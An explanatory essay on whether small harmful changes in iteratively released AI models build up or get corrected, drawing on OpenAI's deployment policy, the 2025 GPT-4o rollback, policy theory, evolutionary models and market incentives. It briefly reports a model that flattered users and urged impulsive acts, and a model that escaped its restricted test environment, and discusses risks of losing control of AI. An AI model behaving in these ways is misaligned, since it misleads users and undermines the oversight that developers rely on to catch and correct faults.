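# Do Small Harmful Changes in AI Accumulate, or Are They Removed?

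## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that build artificial intelligence usually release a model (the trained program that produces the answers), adjust it repeatedly, and replace it after some months. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, calls its version of this practice *iterative deployment*, which means releasing AI systems step by step in order to learn from each before releasing the next. Defenders of the practice expect that a small harmful change will drive away customers, attract lawsuits or embarrass its maker, and that someone will then remove it. Critics think that small harms can get through one at a time and accumulate until their combined effect is irreversible.

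Suppose a developer ships twenty updates a year, and its safety staff judge each one to be at most 1 percent riskier than the version before. No single update looks worth stopping. If every update adds the full 1 percent and none is ever removed, then after five years, or a hundred updates, the product is 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, times as risky as it was at the start. If instead someone spots the bad updates and the developer reverses them within days, the risk stays close to where it began. The release schedule and the safety judgements are the same in both cases, so the difference in risk comes from what happens after release.

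Real schedules follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, which was then a main model in ChatGPT. All five focused on personality and helpfulness, and an update often combined many minor adjustments that staff had tested separately.

### What a change consists of, and who can undo it

An *incremental change* is one step in a series of AI changes that looks small compared with the step before it. It can be a new model or a fine-tuning update, in which the developer trains an existing model further. OpenAI says that to make ChatGPT, its staff first train a base model on examples of good answers written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning: the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated responses more likely. The signals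 measure things such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Adding one signal, or giving another less weight, is enough to change how the finished model behaves.

Other changes need no training. A developer can rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. The developer can also add memory, so that the model carries details from one conversation into later ones, or connect the model to tools that search the web, run code or send email. Finally, the developer can let the model act more independently, going from a single approved action to hours of unsupervised work.

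These changes also interact. OpenAI's April 2025 update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and had not announced it in advance, but later concluded that no launch is small.

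Who can undo a change depends mostly on who holds the copy of the model. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can perform a *rollback*, which means replacing the released version with an earlier one. OpenAI did this in April 2025. It first rewrote the system prompt late on a Sunday night to reduce the worst of the behaviour, then on Monday began a full rollback that took about 24 hours. Users could complain or leave, but only OpenAI could restore the old version. Customers often control tools and permissions, so a firm that has given an AI agent access to its mail can withdraw that access. A change is hardest to undo when the developer has published the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run the model. Everyone who downloaded the weights keeps a working copy, and the developer cannot recall those copies.

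### The case for releasing in steps

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a statement of principles that was online by March 2025, bases the policy on a view of how AI progresses. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do cognitive work as well as a person or better) to arrive in one jump. If that were right, present systems would only be practice for AGI, and developers should treat them with more caution than their actual power warrants. OpenAI now sees the first AGI as one in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is continuous in this way, developers learn how to make the next system safe by deploying the current one, so OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

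In an older statement, OpenAI says it hopes to avoid a situation with only "one shot to get it right". It argues that gradual release gives people and governments time to see what the technology does, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes are still fairly low. The company adds that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong, which makes it hard to plan without experience.

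The argument needs more than continuity, though. The next system must resemble the present one closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Harm must show up in use, where somebody will see it, and early enough for the developer to act before the next release. Society must also be able to bear the harm people suffer in the meantime.

OpenAI concedes that lessons from earlier models, or from models a developer trained by other methods, are "useful but not definitive" for future systems. It also expects that the risks of some future models may be unacceptable even given the benefits, and says it might keep those models in secure test settings or limit them to trusted users. In the older statement, it promised to change its plans significantly if the balance of upsides and downsides of deployment shifted. So OpenAI does not claim that releasing a model is always better than waiting, but it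 is rather vague about who would notice that the balance had shifted, and from what measurements.

### Objections from inside and outside the company

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputed the company's account of how it handled GPT-2, a language model that it announced in February 2019 and at first withheld for fear of misuse. OpenAI had attributed its approach to the old belief in a sudden jump. Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Brundage, who took part in the discussions about GPT-2, called the release fully consistent with iterative deployment, since the company had put the model out in stages and shared what it learned at each. He worried that if a company looks back on caution as a mistake, it may come to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before it holds anything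 back, and "otherwise, just keep shipping".

The documents from 2019 support Brundage on the history. They also contain an example of step-by-step reasoning. When OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2, it cited a survey in which people had rated the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a ten-point scale. The medium size scored 6.07, the next 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The last increase seemed low, and OpenAI gave that as a reason to be more inclined to release the model. The largest model scored only 0.19 points higher than the next size down, but 0.84 points higher than the medium size. A reviewer who always compares a model with its immediate predecessor never has to consider the larger figure. The *baseline* is the earlier model or state of the world used for comparison, and the *marginal risk* is the risk that a new model adds relative to that baseline, as opposed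 to the total risk.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little between them. He doubted that OpenAI's releases fit that description, because some new systems might differ significantly from anything the company had deployed before.

*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* criticizes the use of the word "continuous". It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and belongs to a series in which each author speaks only for themselves. It points out that AI forecasters call progress continuous when a new observation fits the trend they would have extrapolated from past data. Continuous progress can therefore be very fast, and being able to predict it does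 not make it safe. OpenAI itself expects AI to start transforming the world within a few years, and eventually to make it more different from today's world than today's is from that of the 1500s.

This reply seems right, and it seriously weakens the short form of OpenAI's argument. If progress is continuous, a developer can expect the next system to lie on the curve. But whether there is time to learn anything between two points on the curve depends on its slope. Learning from deployment may still be useful, but continuity alone is not enough to show that it is.

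In October 2026 David Robinson, who had overseen OpenAI's safety reports for twelve launches of frontier models (the most capable of their time), resigned and attacked iterative deployment in *The Atlantic*. He argued that releasing models first and strengthening safeguards later "guarantees periodic failures", and that as capabilities accelerate, companies may lose the chance to learn from their mistakes. If so, he wrote, trial and error has to end. The headline of CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* comes from his essay but omits this condition, which Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is 'Broken'* includes in a fuller quotation. According to CNA, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

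### Gradual growth, gradual harm and reversible harm

People who debate this question often treat three separate claims as one: that AI systems become more capable gradually, that the harm they do grows gradually, and that people can reverse the harm. Someone can accept the first claim and reject the other two.

An attack on a computer network might require ten steps in a row, so that a model that can complete only nine does no damage. If each new model masters one more step, capability rises evenly over ten releases, but all the harm comes with the tenth. Users would have no reason to complain about the first nine. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case inside the company that year, in which a more persistent model found a way out of its restricted test environment after earlier models had given up.

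GPT-2 shows that growth in small steps can still be irreversible. By OpenAI's own measure, the last stage of the release was a tiny step, but OpenAI published the weights, and no one can take them back. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune it for new purposes, which makes this more serious. Withholding the weights would have added only limited safety, because OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, so the release was irreversible but, as far as anyone knows, did no irreversible harm. If serious harm had appeared later, the small size of the last step would not have helped anyone remove it.

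Even a successful rollback does not reverse all the effects of a harmful change. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o within about a day, but a user who had spent that weekend acting on the sycophantic version's advice would still face the consequences.

### The vocabulary of correction

*Ex post correction* means removing or repairing a change after it has been released and caused harm, rather than catching the fault beforehand by testing. The *correction lag* is the time from the release of a harmful change to its removal. The April 2025 update began rolling out on a Thursday and was gone by about the following Tuesday, a lag of roughly five days. The lag was short partly because the fault was conspicuous. If a fault took a year to become noticeable, then at GPT-4o's pace of five major updates a year, about five more updates would have been added on top of it by then.

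*Selection* is a process in which harmful variants become rarer because the harm makes them lose users, money or legal standing, or fail to survive. It can work without anyone understanding the fault, because customers may leave until the product shrinks or its maker fails. But selection responds to how much a variant hurts its maker, which may be a poor guide to how much harm it does. When OpenAI tested its April update, for example, selection by user preference favoured the worse variant. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users to compare reactions, and those users appeared to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals.

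Selection can also fail because the people who suffer have no dealings with the company. Such harm is an *externality*, meaning that it falls on people other than those who chose the action. In 2019, OpenAI reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to generate propaganda for four ideologies. The readers of such propaganda are not the developer's customers, so they have no subscription to cancel. The harm puts no pressure on the developer unless a court, a regulator or bad publicity imposes consequences.

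A *threshold* is a level of accumulated change beyond which harm rises sharply or becomes irreversible. The imaginary developer's factor of 2.7 might be tolerable if the threshold lies at ten and disastrous if it lies at two. People seldom know in advance where the threshold is. The MIRI reply makes this complaint about OpenAI's plan to have AI help solve the problem of controlling AI, arguing that no one knows how capable a system must be to help, how capable it must be to cause a catastrophe, or whether the two levels differ meaningfully.

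Crossing some thresholds leads to *ruin*, a loss from which the system cannot recover, so nothing can be learned from it in time. Robinson had this in mind when he compared AI with nuclear power. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports his argument that an irreversible loss of control over AI would do much greater harm than any single reactor meltdown. The nuclear industry could study its accidents and redesign its plants, but trial and error works only if someone is still able to try again after a failure.

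### Who does the correcting

Correction can come through four channels. The most direct is the developer, which sees how people use the model and can retrain it, restrict it or roll it back. The developer can also act before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards. But a developer also has reasons to hesitate, because it has paid for the update and expects to earn from it.

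Users correct harmful changes by complaining, giving poor ratings and leaving. They can respond only to harm they notice and dislike, and leaving does little to correct a fault if every rival product has it too.

Courts and insurers can put financial pressure on developers. A court can make a developer pay for an injury, but usually only if an injured person comes forward and can show what caused the harm. An insurer can act before any judgment by raising its price or refusing to cover a product as soon as it becomes worried about likely losses. A customer that cannot get cover may then decide not to use the product.

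Regulators can set conditions before release and, where the law allows, fine a company or order a product off the market afterwards. They can also act for people who never bought anything from the developer, which makes them the natural choice for dealing with externalities, but they need information that the developer usually holds. OpenAI has said that companies like itself should submit to independent audits before releasing new systems, and that there should be public standards for when a developer must pull a model from production.

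## When small harmful changes are removed: the theory

The case for moving in small steps and repairing mistakes afterwards is older than AI. The political scientist Charles Lindblom made it for government policy in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959). He imagined an administrator deciding what to do about inflation. In theory, the administrator could rank every value at stake, such as full employment and the protection of small savings, list every possible policy, including abolishing markets, and work out which serves those values best. Lindblom thought people could do this only for very simple problems. In practice, officials start from the present policy, compare a few options that differ slightly from it, pick one and see what happens. He called this method "successive limited comparisons", or muddling through.

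Lindblom thought that small steps protect officials from lasting mistakes. Officials can roughly predict what the next step will do from similar past steps, without having to forecast the effects of something untried. Each step also tests the forecast behind the previous one, and officials can usually repair a recent small error quickly. Travelwest's *Incrementalism or muddling through* (2020), a short summary of his work, mentions a side effect. Because officials know the past sequence of decisions much better than outsiders do, both may talk intelligently and still find each other unsatisfactory. Something similar may happen between AI developers and their critics.

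The method has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of GPT-2 sizes, because nobody measures what the small changes add up to. Lindblom relied on other agencies and interest groups to object when a policy neglected something they cared about. This protects only people who know that a policy is hurting them and have someone to speak for them.

### Trial and error as a source of safety

Aaron Wildavsky, a political scientist at Berkeley, extended the argument from policy to physical danger in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", in which nobody may try anything until they can show it will do no harm. Anticipation, as he used the term, means trying to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, quotes his description of it as "a mode of control by a central mind". Wildavsky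 usually preferred resilience, meaning learning from error how to bounce back in better shape.

Wildavsky's main reason was that preventing harm has risks of its own. An overview of his thought by Contemporary Thinkers gives the example of a ban on a chemical that is very slightly toxic but has a long record of use. Manufacturers may replace it with one they know much less about, and the ban may then leave people less safe. *Risks in the Modern World*, a summary by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, adds his argument that an expensive safety rule can cause deaths by making people poorer, because richer people can buy better food and see doctors more often. He wanted every such rule to save more people than it kills.

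Days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) asked in a letter, *Trial Without Error*, whether the breakdown refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought it did not, because accidents show that risk is part of life. That is a fair reply for accidents that people can learn from, but it does not cover ruin. Wildavsky agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, so he differed from advocates of precaution mainly over how often such cases arise. He also did not trust lawsuits to correct errors. Tort law lets injured people claim compensation, and one chapter of Wildavsky's book is titled "From Resilience to Anticipation: Why the Tort Law is Unsafe".

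### Slow adoption as time to adapt

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think there will be enough time for trial and error with AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish the invention of new AI methods from the development of products and from diffusion, the spread of those products' use through society. They argue that benefits and risks come mainly from use, so a sudden advance in a laboratory matters less than how quickly people and organisations change their habits. They expect those changes to take decades.

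Narayanan and Kapoor use electricity as their historical model. For nearly forty years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. They expect even slower progress where mistakes have serious consequences. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because safety limited how much each round of road testing could expand on the last. They apply the same reasoning to a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. They argue that if it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important.

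*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a published debate between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, who studies the risks of advanced AI. They disagree mostly about advance warning. Narayanan gave a further reason for letting weak systems fail in public. He said that some safety measures hold a danger back completely until they fail, and society then faces the full-sized problem without having built an "immune system" against smaller versions of it. If weak models spread first, defences can grow along with them.

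Cotra replied that this assumes defence will keep up with attack and that a clear warning will come before it is too late. She feared that companies would use AI mostly internally, to develop still better AI, so that outsiders would see little until a far more capable system appeared. She also pointed out that the first disaster depends on the least cautious user, so it could come before AI has reached cautious adopters such as hospitals. Narayanan accepted that his view relies on early warning. He said that he would substantially change his mind if he saw AI systems inside these companies working at the level of team leaders, handling procurement and moving large sums of money. When Cotra asked him to imagine a trial in which AI talked high school students through making smallpox, he said he could see a case for some form of pause, if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the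 capability from attackers.

Cotra's objection about the first user seems right. Slow diffusion limits harm that grows with the number of users, such as bad advice in millions of conversations, but it does little against harm that one user can cause alone. Narayanan and Kapoor name another exception, a company so large that it could "take down civilization with it" before the market punished its carelessness. Partly for this reason, they want governments to strengthen defences and prevent concentrations of power rather than wait for markets to act.

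### How selective breeding filters out mistakes

*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014) explains in more detail why some mistakes disappear without anyone planning it. Much of the paper is about when trial and error is safe, though it is known as an attack on genetically modified crops.

The argument begins with the difference between harm that stays local and harm that spreads. When mistakes happen independently in many places, no single one has much effect on the total, and the distribution of total harm is thin-tailed. For example, a single day cannot account for 99 percent of a year's heart attacks. When the places depend on one another, one failure can set off others and dominate the total, as in a pandemic or the financial crash of 2008. The distribution is then fat-tailed, and a long quiet period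 is weak evidence about the next event.

They also argue that small shocks do not add up in anything that has lasted. Millions of earthquakes occur every year, and if each one slightly damaged a coffee cup on a table, the cup would soon fall apart. Instead it only wobbles, although one large earthquake would break it. This describes things that recover fully between shocks well. But metal can crack after many small bends, and a new technology hasn't survived long enough to show whether it recovers fully or accumulates damage.

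Selective breeding works as a filter because a new variety starts out rare. If a farmer's new strain of wheat turns out to be poisonous or fails in a dry year, the farmer and the neighbours stop growing it, and other villages still have the old strain. A good strain spreads over many seasons, so the number of people exposed to it grows as experience with it accumulates. Taleb and colleagues add that selection stops being effective if new variants arrive faster than people can learn which ones are harmful.

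In their view, genetic engineering bypasses the filter. A laboratory can put a fish gene into a tomato, a combination that no farmer has ever grown. A seed company can then sell the result across continents before anyone has seen its long-term effects. By 2014, almost 90 percent of American corn and 94 percent of soybeans were genetically modified. Engineered plants can also crossbreed with wild ones, and nobody can then separate them. They compare this to diseases that jump from animals to people. A pathogen tends to become milder in its usual host, because a host that dies too soon cannot pass it on, but it has not gone through this process in a new host.

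Taleb and colleagues treat the harm from ruin as infinite because the loss is permanent, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. Taking a small risk of ruin repeatedly also makes eventual ruin almost certain. They conclude that anyone proposing an action that might cause global ruin must show with near-certainty that it is safe. They do not apply this rule to small amounts of nuclear power, because experts have studied a reactor's dangers at length and an accident does mostly local damage. They also approve of the internet, Wikipedia and app stores, where common rules let people add small changes and test them in real conditions. For systems that are too closely connected, they recommend barriers that keep a failure from spreading.

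By this reasoning, an update to a popular chatbot resembles engineered seed more than a farmer's new strain. The developer can give every user the new version within days, leaving nobody on the old one. A developer can restore some of the filtering by releasing an update to a few users first. But the sycophantic version of GPT-4o passed such a trial, so a staged release helps only if somebody measures the harm.

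### What happened to the modified crops

After farmers had grown genetically engineered crops commercially for about twenty years, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the evidence in *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). The committee found no substantiated evidence that food from these crops was less safe than food from conventional ones. It compared long-term health data from the United States and Canada, where people had eaten such food since the 1990s, with data from Britain and western Europe, where people had eaten much less, and saw no difference in disease that it could attribute to the crops. It also found no conclusive proof that the crops had caused environmental problems. It did report that weeds and insects had evolved resistance to the chemicals and toxins used with the crops, a major agricultural problem.

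In a 2023 review, the entomologists Bruce Tabashnik, Jeffrey Fabrick and Yves Carrière examined pest resistance to the insect-killing toxins that engineered crops produce. They looked at 73 cases, each covering one pest species, one toxin and one country. The number of cases in which resistance made the crops less useful in the field rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. In 30 cases, they found no loss of susceptibility to the toxin.

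The ecological and medical disaster that Taleb and colleagues feared has not happened. They would not accept this as a refutation, since they compare such reasoning to calling Russian roulette safe because the last player survived. They have a point, because if the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, then at 95 percent confidence, thirty years without one rules out only an annual chance above about 10 percent. With an annual chance of one in a thousand, there would probably have been no catastrophe in that time either.

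But if no number of harmless years can count against the forecast, it depends entirely on the mechanism behind it, and the record gives that mechanism less support. The harm that did appear built up over years, differed from region to region, and gave farmers time to respond, for example by planting ordinary crops nearby so that susceptible insects survive to breed with resistant ones. The 2014 paper's example of uniform planting, the potato famine of the nineteenth century, involved no genetic engineering. The National Academies likewise advised regulators to judge a new plant by its traits and not by the method used to breed it. The paper's account of copying and speed holds up best, because a fault is hard to filter out when everyone receives it at once, whoever or whatever produced it.

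### Why a few competitors filter mild harms badly

Biologists can calculate how well selection removes a harmful variant using a standard model called the Moran process. It starts with a population of N individuals, one of which carries a variant with relative fitness r. If r is 0.99, the variant reproduces 1 percent less well than the normal type. At each step, one individual reproduces, with a chance proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces an individual drawn at random. The population size stays at N, and the variant eventually either dies out or takes over completely.

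However many carriers there are at a given moment, losing one is 1/r times as likely as gaining one. The variant is thus in the position of a gambler who plays a slightly unfair game until he has lost everything or won everything on the table. Solving the gambler's problem for a single starting coin gives the probability that the variant takes over:

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/rᴺ)

A variant that is neither better nor worse than the normal type takes over with probability 1/N, by pure chance.

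| Competitors (N) | Relative fitness (r) | Probability of takeover | Pure chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.99 | 0.0000004 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.196 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.2 |

A 1 percent handicap makes a variant about 2,300 times less likely to take over a group of a thousand competitors than it would be by chance alone, but only 2 percent less likely to take over a group of five. To take over a group of five, a variant needs a net gain of just four places, and a slight disadvantage has little effect over so few steps. In a group of a thousand it needs 999, and the disadvantage works against it at every step. As a rule of thumb, selection begins to outweigh luck when the handicap multiplied by the number of competitors exceeds 1, so a 1 percent handicap requires about a hundred competitors. In a group of five, even a variant half as fit as normal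 still takes over about 3 percent of the time.

A thousand competitors produce more harmful variants than five do, but this hardly affects the comparison. If each competitor produces them at the same rate, the larger group produces 200 times as many, but mild harms still take over about 2,000 times less often in that group.

Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the calculation suggests that competition among them would remove gross faults, while mild ones would persist or disappear almost by chance. But the formula assumes that nobody is trying to correct faults, and companies do try. Their engineers design and test changes, which removes many bad ones before release. Companies also copy each other. A rival can adopt a popular feature within weeks without anybody going out of business, so both harmful practices and repairs can spread much faster than in the Moran process.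 Most importantly, managers can look ahead. A company that expects a scandal may withdraw a product before it loses any customers, and with that kind of foresight, five competitors may be enough to remove mild faults too.

Another biological model, Muller's ratchet, shows how mild harms can build up when there is no way back to an earlier version. The geneticist Hermann Muller considered organisms that reproduce without sex, whose offspring inherit all their parent's harmful mutations and sometimes add new ones. By chance, the individuals with the fewest mutations may leave no offspring. Exact reversals are very rare, so the population has then lost its best type for good, and the process repeats from a slightly worse one. In a common version of the model, the least damaged group has about N × e^(−U/s) members, where U is the average number of new harmful mutations per offspring and s is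 the handicap each one causes. With N at 1000 and U at 0.1, a handicap of 5 percent leaves about 135 individuals in that group. A handicap of 1 percent leaves an average of 0.05, so the group soon vanishes. Taleb and colleagues cite research on this ratchet when they say that selection works only up to a limited rate of change. Sexual reproduction can stop the ratchet by combining healthy parts of different genomes. Software developers can avoid it more easily by storing the old version, but this helps only while users are able and willing to go back to it.

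### Markets select for profit

Economists have their own theory of selection. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), Armen Alchian argued that firms cannot know in advance which decision will earn the most. Firms that make a profit, whether through skill or luck, survive, and other firms imitate them. Milton Friedman used a similar idea in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953) to defend the assumption that firms maximise their returns. He reasoned that a manager may go by habit or guesswork, but a firm whose behaviour is far from profitable is unlikely to stay in business for long.

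Neither argument is directly about harm. A market removes a harmful practice to the extent that the harm reduces profit, for instance when customers notice it or a court awards damages. If the practice is profitable, r is above 1 and competition helps it spread. With r at 1.1, a variant takes over a group of a thousand with a probability of 0.09, about ninety times the probability by chance alone. More competition is therefore as good at spreading profitable practices as it is at removing unprofitable ones.

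Self-driving cars are an example of the favourable case. Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo, which had a cautious safety culture and the best safety results, with two more careless rivals. Cruise lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They believe that poor safety contributed to both failures. This is hard to prove with so few companies, and market pressure was not the only cause, because a regulator took away Cruise's licence.

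Narayanan and Kapoor also list industries in which competition made safety worse, including American steamboats, mines, meatpacking and garment factories. Customers could not easily judge how safe a product was, and companies could leave others to bear the cost of accidents. Under these conditions, competition rewards whoever spends least on safety. They say such races end once regulation makes companies pay for the consequences of their safety practices.

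*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) works out these incentives mathematically for AI. One company supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses reputation or pays a penalty. The supplier first decides how much to spend on safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each firm, the firms add safety training of their own, and finally they compete for customers.

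An agency's cost per unit sold is a + b/Kᵝ. Here K is the effective amount of safety training data behind its model, a is the cost that would remain with perfect training, b is the penalty that the agency bears for accidents, and β describes how quickly accidents decline as data increases. An agency that is adding data of its own stops when one more example would cost more than it saves, which happens at

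K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the price of one example and A measures how strongly the agency's profit depends on its costs. Take β = 1 for simplicity. If an agency pays for only a quarter of the harm it causes, b is a quarter of what it should be, K falls by half, and preventable accidents become twice as common. So firms in this model do correct harm without anybody going bankrupt, but only in proportion to what the harm costs them.

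Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit, because each hopes to take business from the others. The supplier, by contrast, may invest too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but bargaining lets it collect only part of that benefit in fees. It still has some reason to invest even if nobody can sue it, since it can charge more for a safer model. Legal minimum standards raise investment in the model, although very strict ones cut profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. Moving part of the existing liability from the agencies to the supplier changes only the fees, because the supplier passes the cost on.

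These results depend on restrictive assumptions. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly, and considers only markets in which access to AI does not let one firm drive out the rest. The main measure of welfare also omits direct harm to consumers. When an appendix adds that harm, the best level of safety spending does not always rise, because a safer model lowers costs, so firms sell more, and greater use causes more accidents. The model gives good reason to expect correction of ordinary errors that embarrass the business using the AI, but no reason to expect correction of harm to strangers who have no claim on that business.

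### The conditions for removal

The theories cover different subjects but depend on much the same six conditions. First, the harm has to be visible. Epic, a medical software company, sold hospitals a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor report that it missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which is no use for an early warning. People found the fault because they could check the tool's predictions against which patients developed sepsis, but many harms have no such clear test.

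People must also be able to trace the harm to its cause. After a car crash, investigators can usually tell whether the vehicle was at fault, and if it was, its maker's reputation suffers at once. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms cause. Even when customers leave without knowing what went wrong, the losses must fall on the product that did the damage rather than on the whole industry.

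When harm stays local, the people it doesn't reach provide a comparison and a working alternative. Reversibility matters because finding a fault does little good if nobody can undo it, as with engineered plants that have crossed with wild ones or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Both conditions become more important as the possible harm grows, because late discovery and imperfect repair are tolerable for a rude chatbot but not for a design for a new pathogen.

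Whoever caused the harm must also lose something by it. When they don't, as with the steamboats, a regulator or court can sometimes impose a loss on them. This condition is therefore easier to restore than the others, provided the harm is visible and traceable enough for a regulator or court to act on.

Finally, people have to correct harmful changes faster than new ones arrive. In a steady state, the average number of uncorrected faults equals the number that arrive per year multiplied by the average correction lag in years. Suppose one of GPT-4o's five major updates in a year is harmful. A lag of five days then leaves an average of about 0.01 uncorrected faults, and a lag of two years leaves two. If faults arrive faster than people can correct them, there is no steady state. A team that can find and repair ten faults a year while twelve arrive falls behind by two every year, even if each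 fault would be easy to correct by itself.

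## When small changes add up: the theory

Lindblom's officials learn by seeing what one small step does before they take the next. The political theorists Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner argued in *Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979) that small-step policy fails when its effects have thresholds or appear late.

A lake can have both problems. Suppose farmers upstream use slightly more fertiliser every year. The water may stay clear for decades, because plants on the lake bed take up the nutrients and hold the mud in place. An official who tested the water after every increase might find it clear thirty times in a row. Then algae spread, block the light and kill the plants, and the water turns green within a few summers. Going back to the previous year's amount of fertiliser would not help much, because by then the mud holds enough nutrients to feed the algae for years.

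Thresholds can also make a good policy look useless. A town that tries one bus a day will attract few passengers, even if a bus every ten minutes would be full. Either way, officials need some theory of how the system works to know what a small trial can show. Lindblom could answer that they move in small steps because they seldom have such a theory. That is a good answer when missing a threshold does little harm, but not when crossing it can't be reversed.

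Small choices by many people can also add up to a result that none of them wanted, even when each choice is sensible for the person making it. The economist Alfred Kahn described this in *The Tyranny of Small Decisions* (1966), using the example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. The trains ran in any weather, but travellers drove or flew when conditions were good and took the train mainly when they were bad. The railway could not cover its costs and ended the service, which left the town without reliable transport in winter. Travellers had only been able to choose how to make each trip, not whether to keep the railway. Kahn wrote, in a passage quoted in Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016), that consumers can be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts" in which they choose.

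Kahn's argument also depends on the travellers having been willing to pay enough to keep the trains, if asked. Otherwise closing the line was the right decision. Living Economics' summary of the essay adds that only governments can put such large choices to voters, and that lobbying or lack of foresight often stops them. Companies that give junior work to AI may be in the travellers' position. Each saves a salary, but if they all do it, none will have experienced staff to promote in ten years.

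### Three ways for risk to build up

Taleb and colleagues warned that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will almost certainly be ruined in the end. Suppose each release of an AI model carries a 1 percent risk of ruin, independent of the others. Over 50 releases, the chance of ruin is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. Over 500, it is above 99 percent.

The result is different if developers learn from each release. If the risk starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth every time, the risks are 0.01, 0.009, 0.0081 and so on, and they never add up to more than 0.1. The chance of ruin then stays below 10 percent however many releases follow. With independent risks that are all below 100 percent, ruin is certain in the long run only if their sum grows without limit, and even then it can take extremely long. If the first release carries a 1 percent risk, the second half of that, the third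 a third, and so on, the sum grows without limit, but the chance of ruin after a million releases is still only about 13 percent.

If the risk instead rises by a tenth with each release, because each model can do more damage than the last, the chance of ruin reaches 44 percent within 20 releases. So the chance of ruin depends less on the size of the first risk than on whether safety improves faster than the models become dangerous.

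Harm can also build up without any single disaster. Let H be the stock of uncorrected harm, and suppose each release adds one unit while correction removes a share d of whatever was already there. After release number n, the stock is

Hₙ = (1 − d) × Hₙ₋₁ + 1

The stock grows until correction removes one unit per release (d × H = 1), the same amount that arrives, so it levels off at 1/d. If harm is irreversible above a threshold of 8, correcting 20 percent per release is enough, because the stock never exceeds 5, but correcting 10 percent is not, because the stock rises toward 10 and passes 8 at the 16th release. Early measurements would hardly distinguish the two cases, since after three releases the stock is 2.4 with 20 percent correction and 2.7 with 10 percent.

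In a third model, each existing unit of harm produces g more units between one release and the next. The stock levels off at 1/(d − g) if d is larger than g, and grows without limit if g is larger.

| Share corrected (d) | New harm per existing unit (g) | Final level | Passes 8 at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 5 | never |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 10 | 16 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | none | 7 |

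Compounding can also keep the stock growing after releases stop. In the first three rows, the stock shrinks once a developer stops releasing models. In the last row, stopping after the fourth release would leave a stock of 4.3, which would keep growing by 5 percent per period and exceed 8 after thirteen more periods. Preventing that would require faster correction or some way to stop the harm from spreading.

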